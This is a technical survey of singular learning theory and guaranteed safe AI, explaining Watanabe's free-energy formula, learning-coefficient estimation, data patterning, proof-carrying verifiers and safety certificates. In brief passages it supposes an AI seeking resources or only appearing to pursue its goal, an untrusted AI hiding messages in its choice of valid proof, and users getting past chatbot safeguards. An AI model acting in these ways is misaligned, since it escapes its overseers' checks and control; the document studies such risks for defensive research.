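Most of ARC's results rest on probability theory, especially on how sums of many small random terms are distributed. The cumulant calculations also use combinatorics to organise sums over diagrams, and the algebra of tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. For a network of width 256, the third-order cumulants fill a table with nearly 17 million entries. ARC used representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices, to extend one of its methods to a wider class of random problems. The no-coincidence conjecture belongs to complexity theory, and the worry about scrambled weights comes from cryptography.

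ARC has been recruiting researchers, but outsiders can do some of the work. Winer describes the search for new estimators as easy to divide among academics, each of whom already understands some class of functions well, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. These tasks are clearly defined and have a clear test of success. The work on real data still requires too much background to hand to outsiders. The agenda also depends on structure in trained networks, where ARC first needs people who can work out what the problem is.

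## Singular learning theory and the study of how networks develop

Trained networks are harder for ARC to explain than random ones because training selects for unusual structure. Researchers in singular learning theory (SLT) study that selection. They treat the loss as a landscape, with a height for each setting of the weights, and argue that its shape governs what a network learns. Many settings fit the training data equally well, but some lie at the bottom of a narrow pit and others on a broad, branching valley floor. Researchers use algebraic geometry to describe these shapes and Bayesian statistics to relate them to learning.

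Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) in the 2000s as a branch of statistics. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, was among those who applied it to AI alignment. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting in June 2023 to bring the two fields together, starting with a week of live-streamed tutorials. Murfet now works at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to alignment.

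Timaeus's researchers want to connect the training data to the shape of the loss, that shape to the structures that form inside the network, and those structures to the network's behaviour on new inputs. Someone who understood each link could watch for a dangerous structure as it formed, or change the data so that a safer one formed instead. The researchers call the study of how a network develops during training *developmental interpretability*. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared the need for such a science to the need to understand steam engines in order to prevent disasters.

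### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, every setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and the loss near the best setting is shaped like a bowl, rising in every direction in proportion to the square of the distance.

A neural network can compute the same function with different weights. For example, if the weights going into a ReLU neuron are doubled and the weights coming out are halved, the network still computes the same function. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. The best settings of the weights therefore form curves and surfaces along which the loss does not change. Statisticians call such a model singular.

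The classical formulas then give absurd answers. For a regular model with d parameters and n examples, the standard penalty for complexity is (d/2) log n, where log is the natural logarithm. For a network with a million weights that learns to sort 10,000 images into ten classes, the penalty is about 4.6 million. Random guessing has a total loss of only 10,000 × log 10, or about 23,000, so it scores better than the network under this formula, even though networks of this size often classify new images well.

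Redundant weights alone don't explain why training usually finds a useful rule. As Levine points out, large networks can fit even labels that are pure noise, so they also have the capacity to learn a useless one.

### Watanabe's formula

Watanabe's theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. It starts with a prior φ(w), which gives the plausibility of each setting before any data arrive. It then multiplies the prior by e^(−nL(w)), the probability that the network with weights w gives to the n training examples. Rescaled so that the total is 1, the result is the posterior. The share that goes to one region of weights is proportional to

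Z = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral covers that region. The region's free energy is F = −log Z, so a lower free energy means a larger share.

Let w\* be the best setting in the region, and let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the loss at w\*, averaged over all the data that the source could produce. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε, weighted by the prior. Watanabe showed that, as ε shrinks,

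V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means near-best settings are plentiful. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1. In general, λ is a rational number, which follows from Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities.

After n examples, the factor e^(−nL(w)) has all but eliminated the settings where K is much larger than 1/n. What remains is roughly e^(−nL(w\*)) times V(1/n), and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

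F ≈ nL(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The error stays bounded as n grows. The proof requires the loss to be analytic (described by a power series around each point) and to meet some milder conditions.

Comparing two models with two weights each shows how much λ can matter. One is a straight line, which predicts w₁ + w₂x. The other is a tiny network that multiplies x by w₁ and then by w₂, so it predicts w₁w₂x. Suppose the right answer is always 0, the loss is squared error, and x has mean 0 and variance 1. Then K = w₁² + w₂² for the line and K = w₁²w₂² for the network. The prior is uniform over weights between −1 and 1.

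- For the line, the settings with K ≤ ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1 and there is no logarithm, so λ = 1 and m = 1.
- For the network, K ≤ ε whenever |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. These settings form a cross around the two axes, with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is ½ and the logarithm appears once, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross an area of about 0.22.

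With n = 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2 and log log n about 2.2. The penalty is 9.2 for the line and 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 for the network, although both have two weights. If both fit the data equally well, the formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour the network by a factor of e^6.8, or about 900. Computing the integrals directly gives about 630, because the formula leaves out a constant. The line would have to fit better by about 0.0007 per example to offset its larger penalty.

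The same competition takes place between regions of a single network's weights. The term nL grows faster than λ log n, so a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can hold most of the posterior at first and lose it to a more accurate solution as the number of examples grows. Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example and its λ is 5 lower. If the two multiplicities are equal, the regions tie when n/log n = 5/0.001 = 5,000, or at about 55,000 examples, and most of the posterior then moves to the accurate solution. SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition, and they look for similar jumps in ordinary training.

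### Measuring the coefficient in a real network

A trained network sits at one point in the landscape, so researchers need the value of λ around that point. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined this quantity and proposed a way to estimate it. Informally, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when halving an already small error. It can rarely be worked out by hand. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each model generally needs its own mathematical analysis.

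The estimate uses stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. Take a small step downhill on the loss, using a random batch of examples.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards w\*, and add random noise.
4. Record the loss and repeat many times.
5. Subtract the loss at w\* from the average recorded loss, and multiply the result by n/log n.

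The noise is set so that, once the random movement of the weights has settled into a steady pattern, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the estimate. The steepness of the rise doesn't matter, because the weights move less far in steeper directions. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing. For K = w₁² + w₂², the two quadratic directions add up to 1, which is the correct value.

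Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers and for which Aoyagi had derived the true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different training settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had fallen to zero and so no longer differed between networks. Nobody knows the true λ for a network like this, so the estimates are informative only when compared with one another.

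Sampling can fail in several ways. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) shows runs in which the estimate explodes or never settles, or in which the sampler leaves the region around w\*. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), standard SGLD can also return a plausible but inaccurate number without warning, whereas failures are visible in a version that adapts its step size to each weight. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers often depart from the noise level the theory prescribes because the sampler behaves better at other levels.

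A more basic problem appeared at larger scale. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the landscape near the trained network. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to keep the predictions intact, the pull determined the result and the loss hardly affected it.

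### From stages of training to spectroscopy

The first experiments looked for phase transitions. In 2023 Chen and colleagues followed small networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, and saw "opposing staircases", in which the loss dropped in steps while λ rose in steps. The 2024 study of transformers extended this work to a small language model with about 3 million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. The study focused on in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using what came earlier in the text. According to Carroll, who worked on the study, this ability emerges in discrete stages that can be detected from the geometry of the loss without knowing beforehand what the network is learning.

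Researchers then estimated λ for single attention heads by letting only one head's weights vary at a time. In the interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said this had led to the discovery of a new circuit, a group of components that work together on one task.

More recent work measures how components respond to a change in the data. Suppose the training text contained slightly more cases in which word y follows context x. An attention head's *susceptibility* to that case is how much more, or less, freely its weights could then vary without harming the loss. Because susceptibility is a covariance, researchers can estimate it without retraining the model. They use SGLD to vary the head's weights, record the overall loss and the loss on word y, and measure how closely the two move together.

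Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, compared measuring susceptibilities with shining light on a molecule and inferring its structure from the frequencies it absorbs. For each of 780,000 examples of a word in context, they calculated the susceptibility of every attention head in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. A clustering algorithm then grouped the examples with similar lists of susceptibilities.

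It found 510 clusters. The model's response separated an asterisk that means multiplication from one that marks italics. It also grouped different symbols that do the same job, such as h, u and y when they stand for variables after a multiplication sign. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that covered more than 90% of the examples.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal values into many simpler features. About half of the clusters (259) had a matching feature in a related model with 70 million weights. These matches suggest that susceptibilities detect something real, but they also mean that an existing tool had found much of the same structure. The other clusters might be new discoveries, or the comparison might have missed their matches because it used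 a different model and put each example in only one cluster.

The clusters stayed recognisable in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on larger models, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, though larger models ought to recognise more patterns. They suspect that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in more dimensions. According to Ji and colleagues, others have since applied SLT estimates to a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and a 9-billion-weight reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training.

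### Patterning: choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities predict how data affect a network's structure, one can also work backwards from a desired change in structure to a change in the data. A small change in the data, dh, and the resulting change in measurements of the structure, dμ, are related by dμ = χ dh, where χ is the table of susceptibilities. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose the dμ they want and solve for the smallest dh that would produce it.

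Wang and Murfet first tried this on the 3-million-weight language model. Such models develop an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the current word is "the", the circuit predicts "cat". They used susceptibilities to identify the words in the training text most closely tied to this circuit, then trained 16 new models in four groups of four, with those words counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. When the words counted for nothing, the circuit almost never formed. When they counted four times as much, it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

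That result is not very surprising, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it for doing so. In a harder test, small transformers had to classify strings of brackets, such as (()()), as correctly formed or not. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every badly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ))((. The training examples therefore fitted both *Nested*, a rule that checks the nesting, and *Equal-Count*, a rule that only compares the two totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings afterwards showed which rule it had learned.

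Both rules have zero loss, so Watanabe's formula predicts that networks will learn the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find examples that would raise the λ of one rule but not the other. They built two new training sets and trained 100 networks on each, plus 100 on the original data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
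|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Raise λ for Nested | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Raise λ for Equal-Count | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means that a network learned Nested, and one near 0 means that it learned Equal-Count. The "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, worked as planned. λ rose for Nested, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings shifted the results as intended, but not for the expected reason. They lowered λ for both rules, more so for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes.

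This experiment bears directly on safety because the two rules give the same answer on every added string. Developers often cannot train on the situation that worries them most, such as a real opportunity for an AI to seize power, but they might still influence what a model would do in it. But the method required networks that had already learned each rule, and the researchers knew what both rules were. Nobody knows the corresponding rules for a large language model. Wang and Murfet's largest test of patterning used the model with 3 million weights.

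### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The training examples depend on what the network does, so Watanabe's original theorem does not apply. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version for this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. It replaces the loss with the regret G, the gap between the expected reward and the best possible one, and gives F ≈ nG + λ log n, where n is the number of attempts at the task. The proof assumes that no single attempt can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment has no chance events and the network can represent a perfect strategy.

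They tested the prediction with a simulated mouse that searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random place in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers, a design common in image recognition, controlled the mouse. Its strategy usually changed in three abrupt stages:

- The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. The mean estimate of λ was 28.
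- It heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that is on the way. The mean was 126.
- It goes straight to the cheese. The mean was 329.

These are averages over 25 networks, and the spread was wide, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last stage. Elliott and colleagues chose the training settings that most often produced all three stages, and at some other settings the networks skipped the middle one. Researchers had already seen reinforcement learning advance in stages. The theory added the prediction that λ would rise at each jump, and it did.

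Elliott and colleagues take this as a warning for safety arguments, which often assume that the designers have made the best strategy safe and that enough training brings an agent close to it. But the free-energy formula can favour a worse strategy if its λ is lower by more than (n/log n) times the difference in regret. If training stopped in the middle stage, the mouse would seek the corner and only appear to want cheese. The same logic might favour an AI that gathers resources in every situation, if that is simpler to represent than a separate plan for each task. They offer this last case as a possibility, and no experiment has tested it.

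### Does the theory explain why networks generalise?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) disputed the suggestion in early expositions of SLT that the theory explains why networks do well on new data. A Bayesian learner's conclusions from limited data depend on its prior and on which weights produce which functions, but Watanabe's theorem holds for almost any choice of either. The theorem therefore cannot explain why neural networks, unlike other singular models, generalise well. It also describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation.

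Skalse's example was a learner that fits the polynomial

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

to the single data point (1, 1). A constant is the simplest curve through this point, but Skalse argued that λ is lowest for x⁴, so the learner would favour a needlessly complex answer. Murfet replied that he was not sure which function has the lower λ. In fact they tie. Given data at enough different values of x, each of the five coefficients has to reach its target and adds ½, so λ is 5/2 for both.

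The general point holds despite this error, since one can build a singular model in which a low λ goes with a complicated function, and Murfet agreed. He thought SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than data can generalise at all, but said that existing results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. SLT relates the error on new data to λ and a second quantity, the singular fluctuation ν, through the formula L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss, but this does not explain why λ and ν are small for real networks.

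Skalse accepted that this step was relevant and non-trivial, but expected more progress from studying which functions occupy the most weight settings. In Skalse's account, simple functions occupy exponentially more of them, which explains generalisation without algebraic geometry. Murfet conceded that some people had come away believing SLT had solved more than it had, and said its value lay in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse agreed that it could help there. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in a comment that Skalse's post should open with the gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently establishes, perhaps in a table. The stronger claim also appears in the published summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

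This dispute matters less for the theory's later experiments, because they use λ to compare solutions within one type of network. Two other objections apply to them more directly.

### Finite data and gradient descent

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's theorem but objects that its errors could be enormous for networks with very many weights, given any realistic amount of data. The theorem also requires exactly flat directions. Suppose the loss rises as 0.000000001u² in some direction u. Because this direction is not exactly flat, it adds ½ to λ by definition, but a learner would need about a billion examples to detect the slope. A commenter on Skalse's post replied that real networks are trained on enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements.

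Ji and colleagues' measurements partly support this objection. They found no clear gap between steep and flat directions in Pythia-1B. As they tightened the tolerance, more directions counted as steep, so the estimate kept growing instead of levelling off at one value of λ.

The other objection is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region where the posterior probability is highest. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent selects. Skalse does not press this objection, because experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. The same commenter disagreed, noting that networks sometimes memorise modular addition when they could have learned the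 general rule.

Wang and Murfet describe the link as a hypothesis with some support, and count their bracket experiment as further evidence. The evidence is fair, because they used a Bayesian calculation to choose the data and gradient descent mostly responded as they had predicted. But the tasks were tiny, and the agreement so far is on the direction of an effect, not its size.

### An outside test

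Timaeus's researchers ran most of these experiments. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether SLT measurements agree with an independent account of how a language model works. They first used standard interpretability methods to identify the 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components that match closing brackets to opening ones. They then measured the loss geometry of every component at 154 points in training.

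At the end of training, deleting components with higher estimates of λ tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues also tracked how the steepness of the loss changed between points in training. These changes had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance, but the correlation was nearly as high (0.50) when they replaced the component's own importance with the median across the model. Most of the agreement therefore reflected a trend that all the components shared.

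They also asked what SLT adds to curvature, the second derivatives of the loss used in classical statistics. As long as the sampler stayed where the model's predictions were intact, the next correction after curvature was about 0.03% of the estimate. The rest was essentially a count of well-determined parameters that MacKay had described in 1992. A sampler that moved further away tracked the formation of one internal variable, the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the local measurements did. This sampler may be detecting something useful, but Watanabe's local theory does not explain what.

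The finding comes from one model and one artificial task. If it holds more widely, algebraic geometry will be more useful for proving theorems than for taking measurements, and many theorems remain to be proved. Nobody has shown how the posterior relates to gradient descent, calculated λ for realistic networks, or extended the reinforcement learning result to environments with chance events. The experiments rely more on sampling methods, linear algebra and programming than on algebraic geometry.

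The bracket experiment is the most distinctive result for safety. Researchers changed how networks behave on unseen inputs by adding only examples on which the competing rules agree. Spectroscopy has so far recovered many patterns that sparse autoencoders also find, and the reinforcement learning theory offers an explanation for a failure researchers had already observed. None of these experiments found or removed a dangerous behaviour in a model that people use.

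## Guaranteed safe AI: proving that a system stays within limits

ARC's researchers and those who use singular learning theory want to explain what goes on inside a trained network. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope to do without such an explanation. A network could produce plans by any method, but a separate program, called a gatekeeper, would block each plan unless it came with a proof that its consequences would stay within agreed limits.

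In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the framework and argue that powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that its developers should have to show that it is safe. Dalrymple launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and Skalse had criticised singular learning theory in 2023. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, but AI developers still rely mostly on testing. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely and then become less safe as human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

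Dalrymple and colleagues also argue for modelling the AI's environment instead of the AI, because the environment may be easier to write down and inspect than the network that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They accept that this could be false in some domains.

### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. For instance, it might require the chance of a collision on any trip to be below one in a million. A *verifier* is a program that produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI's output meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide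 if they worked. The three scales have different lengths, and the same level on two scales is not equivalent.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
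| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
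| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what the search has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

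A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The other parts can vary in strictness within one system. For example, a system could combine a strict model of a car's sensors with a looser model of the people around the car.

Human behaviour is too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a model that gives a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. For example, if a pedestrian near the kerb might step out at any moment, the verifier must show that the car's plan is safe in every case. This approach keeps the model simple but means the car has to drive more slowly.

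The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

Engineers already write specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. The AI then has nothing to gain from optimising further, whereas it could keep increasing an unlimited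 reward.

Verification relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A powerful, untrusted AI can search for the proof because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm it. The AI might still hide a message or a harmful side effect in its choice among several valid answers. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes requiring a second proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. Ammann co-authored the framework and now directs Safeguarded AI.

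### A certificate that bounds a probability

Because a verifier cannot follow every possible future of a system with chance events, it can instead use a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that the system has the desired property.

Suppose that a cooling system controls a room full of computers. Each minute the temperature falls by one degree with probability 2/3 and rises by one degree with probability 1/3. Let x be the number of degrees above the starting temperature, and let x = 10 be unsafe. A certificate for this system is a function V that gives a number for each state and meets three conditions:

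- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average value of V one step later is no higher than its value now.

The function V(x) = 2^(x−10) works, and it equals 1 at x = 10. A rise of one degree doubles V and a fall of one degree halves it, so the average value of V one minute later is ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × ½V = V. At the start, V = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001.

It follows that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most about 0.1%. If the system were frozen as soon as it became unsafe, V would still never rise on average, so its average at any later time would be at most 0.001. Let p be the probability that the system has become unsafe by that time. V is at least 1 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least p. Therefore p is at most 0.001, however distant the later time is. Probability theorists call a quantity that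 never rises on average a supermartingale.

All three conditions must hold in every state, and a careless modeller can miss a state where one fails. Real cooling systems usually switch off at a target temperature. Suppose this one does so at x = 0, so that the temperature stays the same whenever it would otherwise have fallen. The average of V after a minute at x = 0 is then ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × V, or 4/3 of its current value. The third condition fails in this state, so the guarantee no longer holds. The room is now certain to overheat eventually, on average after about 6,100 minutes, or four days.

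A weaker guarantee still holds. V now rises by at most 1/3,072 per minute on average, so the chance of overheating within an hour is at most 1/1,024 + 60/3,072, or about 2%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest time limits of this kind, where a system would run for a fixed period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again.

Nobody could guess V for a power grid controlled by a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann proposes using AI to search for certificates, including *neural certificates*, in which V is a neural network. Training starts from a sample of states. The loss penalises V wherever it is below 1 in an unsafe state or rises on average from a safe one, and gradient descent adjusts V's weights to reduce these violations. An output layer that cannot go below zero keeps V nonnegative, as the first condition requires.

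Zero loss on the sample doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold at the states in between, so a separate program has to check those states. It can treat the conditions as a system of equations and inequalities and search for a state that violates one. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the sample. If it proves that no such state exists, V is a valid certificate.

Another method is to check a fine grid of points and bound how quickly the quantities can change between them. Suppose every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, and the average change in V varies by at most 5 per unit of distance. If V falls by at least 0.05 on average at every grid point, it cannot rise on average anywhere. But with 100 points along each dimension, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with ten needs 10²⁰. Large systems therefore need a way to certify the parts separately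 and combine the results.

### Combining proofs with category theory

Engineers use different modelling languages for different parts of a real system. They might describe a thermostat by a list of on/off rules, the heat in a room by a differential equation, sensor errors by probabilities, and a forecasting module by the weights of a neural network. Ammann argues that choosing any one existing language would limit what the programme can verify. ARIA wants a common foundation for expressing and combining all these kinds of model, and it hopes to build one with category theory.

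A category consists of objects, arrows from one object to another, and a rule for joining arrows end to end. Suppose a thermometer turns a temperature into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, and a controller turns the number into a fan speed. Temperature, voltage, number and fan speed are the objects, and the three devices are the arrows. Joining the thermometer to the converter gives a new arrow from temperature to number. The definition also requires that how the joins are grouped makes no difference, and that each object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. Because these requirements are so few, the arrows could also be programs or random processes.

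In a second category, the objects come with conditions and the arrows come with proofs. Suppose the thermometer provably gives 0 to 5 volts when the temperature is between 0 and 50 °C, and the converter provably gives a number from 0 to 500 when it receives 0 to 5 volts. Combining the two proofs shows that temperatures between 0 and 50 °C give numbers from 0 to 500. If the thermometer could sometimes give 6 volts, the proofs could not be combined, because the converter's proof covers only 0 to 5 volts.

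Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, extend this idea to machines with memory. ARIA funds both of them. Their basic machine has an internal state s, a rule u that gives the next state when an input i arrives, and a rule v that gives the output. To certify it, one chooses a set of safe states, an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs, and proves two things:

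- If s is safe and i meets the assumption, then u(s, i) is safe.
- If s is safe, then v(s) meets the guarantee.

These statements have almost the same form as u and v. Capucci and Myers conclude that a certified machine is a machine in a different category, one whose objects carry conditions, so results about wiring machines together also apply to certified machines. A network of certified machines is certified if the guarantees of its parts, together with the assumption about outside inputs, imply what each part assumes. They also prove that a certificate for a simplified machine carries over to a detailed one if the simplified machine tracks the detailed one step by step. World models depend on such simplifications.

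Their hardest case is stability in continuous time, which engineers usually prove with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases as the system runs. A system that starts in a low-energy region can therefore never leave it. According to *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026), this argument depends on the regions, not on the numbers that define them. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) treat a Lyapunov function as a map, or arrow, from the system to the simplest stable system, so the arrow itself is the proof of stability.

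For systems that receive inputs, Capucci and Myers use a version of the Lyapunov function that inputs can raise and the system itself drains. Suppose x is how far a machine is above its normal temperature, a is the heat it receives from outside, and dx/dt = a − x. The machine warms a second one, whose excess temperature y follows dy/dt = ½x − y. Adding the equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = a − ½x − y.

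Without outside heat, the total always falls. The first machine loses x and passes on only half of that, which leaves enough of what Capucci and Myers call "slack".

If the first machine passes on 2x instead, the total can rise for a while and can no longer be used to prove stability. Giving the first machine's temperature three times the weight solves this, because d(3x + y)/dt = 3a − x − y. But if the second machine also heats the first by 2y, no weighting works. When x and y are equal, each grows at a rate equal to its own size, even though either machine would cool down on its own. Someone must therefore prove that the connections between the parts are safe, as well as certifying each part.

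The paper is about the algebra of such proofs. Capucci and Myers leave for later both practical software and supermartingale certificates like the one for the cooling system. The mathematics of composition is therefore less advanced for the random systems that are Safeguarded AI's highest priority.

Logicians would help to write the specifications. Temporal logic, for example, can express that a temperature must stay below a limit, with probability at least 99.9%, until someone shuts the system down. Ammann also wants to express comparisons, such as a limit on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Logicians also study whether a proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and all the guarantees would depend on this.

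### Proofs about models and the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply only to models, and that models of the physical world are too rough to support strong guarantees. Engineers who formally verified the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover proved that the program had no internal design errors, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Even a small omission can matter, since a modeller who forgets that the cooling system switches off would prove a risk of 0.1% when the true figure is 100%.

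Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being precise. It might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody knows the exact value. A modeller who is unsure whether the cooling switches off can allow for both possibilities, and the verifier will then not certify the 0.1%. This answers Dickson's complaint that a verifier would need complete data about the starting state, but it works only if the model allows for what actually happens. As an example of a useful approximation, Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its engineers simulated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot trained in that simulation went on to beat some human players. Ammann acknowledges that the engineers had no proven limit on the error, so the example supports approximate models more than sound ones.

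Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted the framework, and they offered him co-authorship. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that are both sound and informative. Such models are hard to build. A model in which a pedestrian might do anything is sound, but the only safe plan it allows is to leave the car parked. Whether a model can be both sound and informative probably depends on the domain, and a working example would be better evidence than further argument. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration and called the agenda "vaporware" for lack of one. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would test it.

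Ammann would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection seems hasty, because the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, which the monitor tests. In one such design, the verifier only has to confirm, looking about two steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than prove that the advanced AI is always safe. The model then has to be accurate over a much shorter period, but the design requires a working backup and harms that someone can still reverse, so it may suit a power grid but not the release of a virus.

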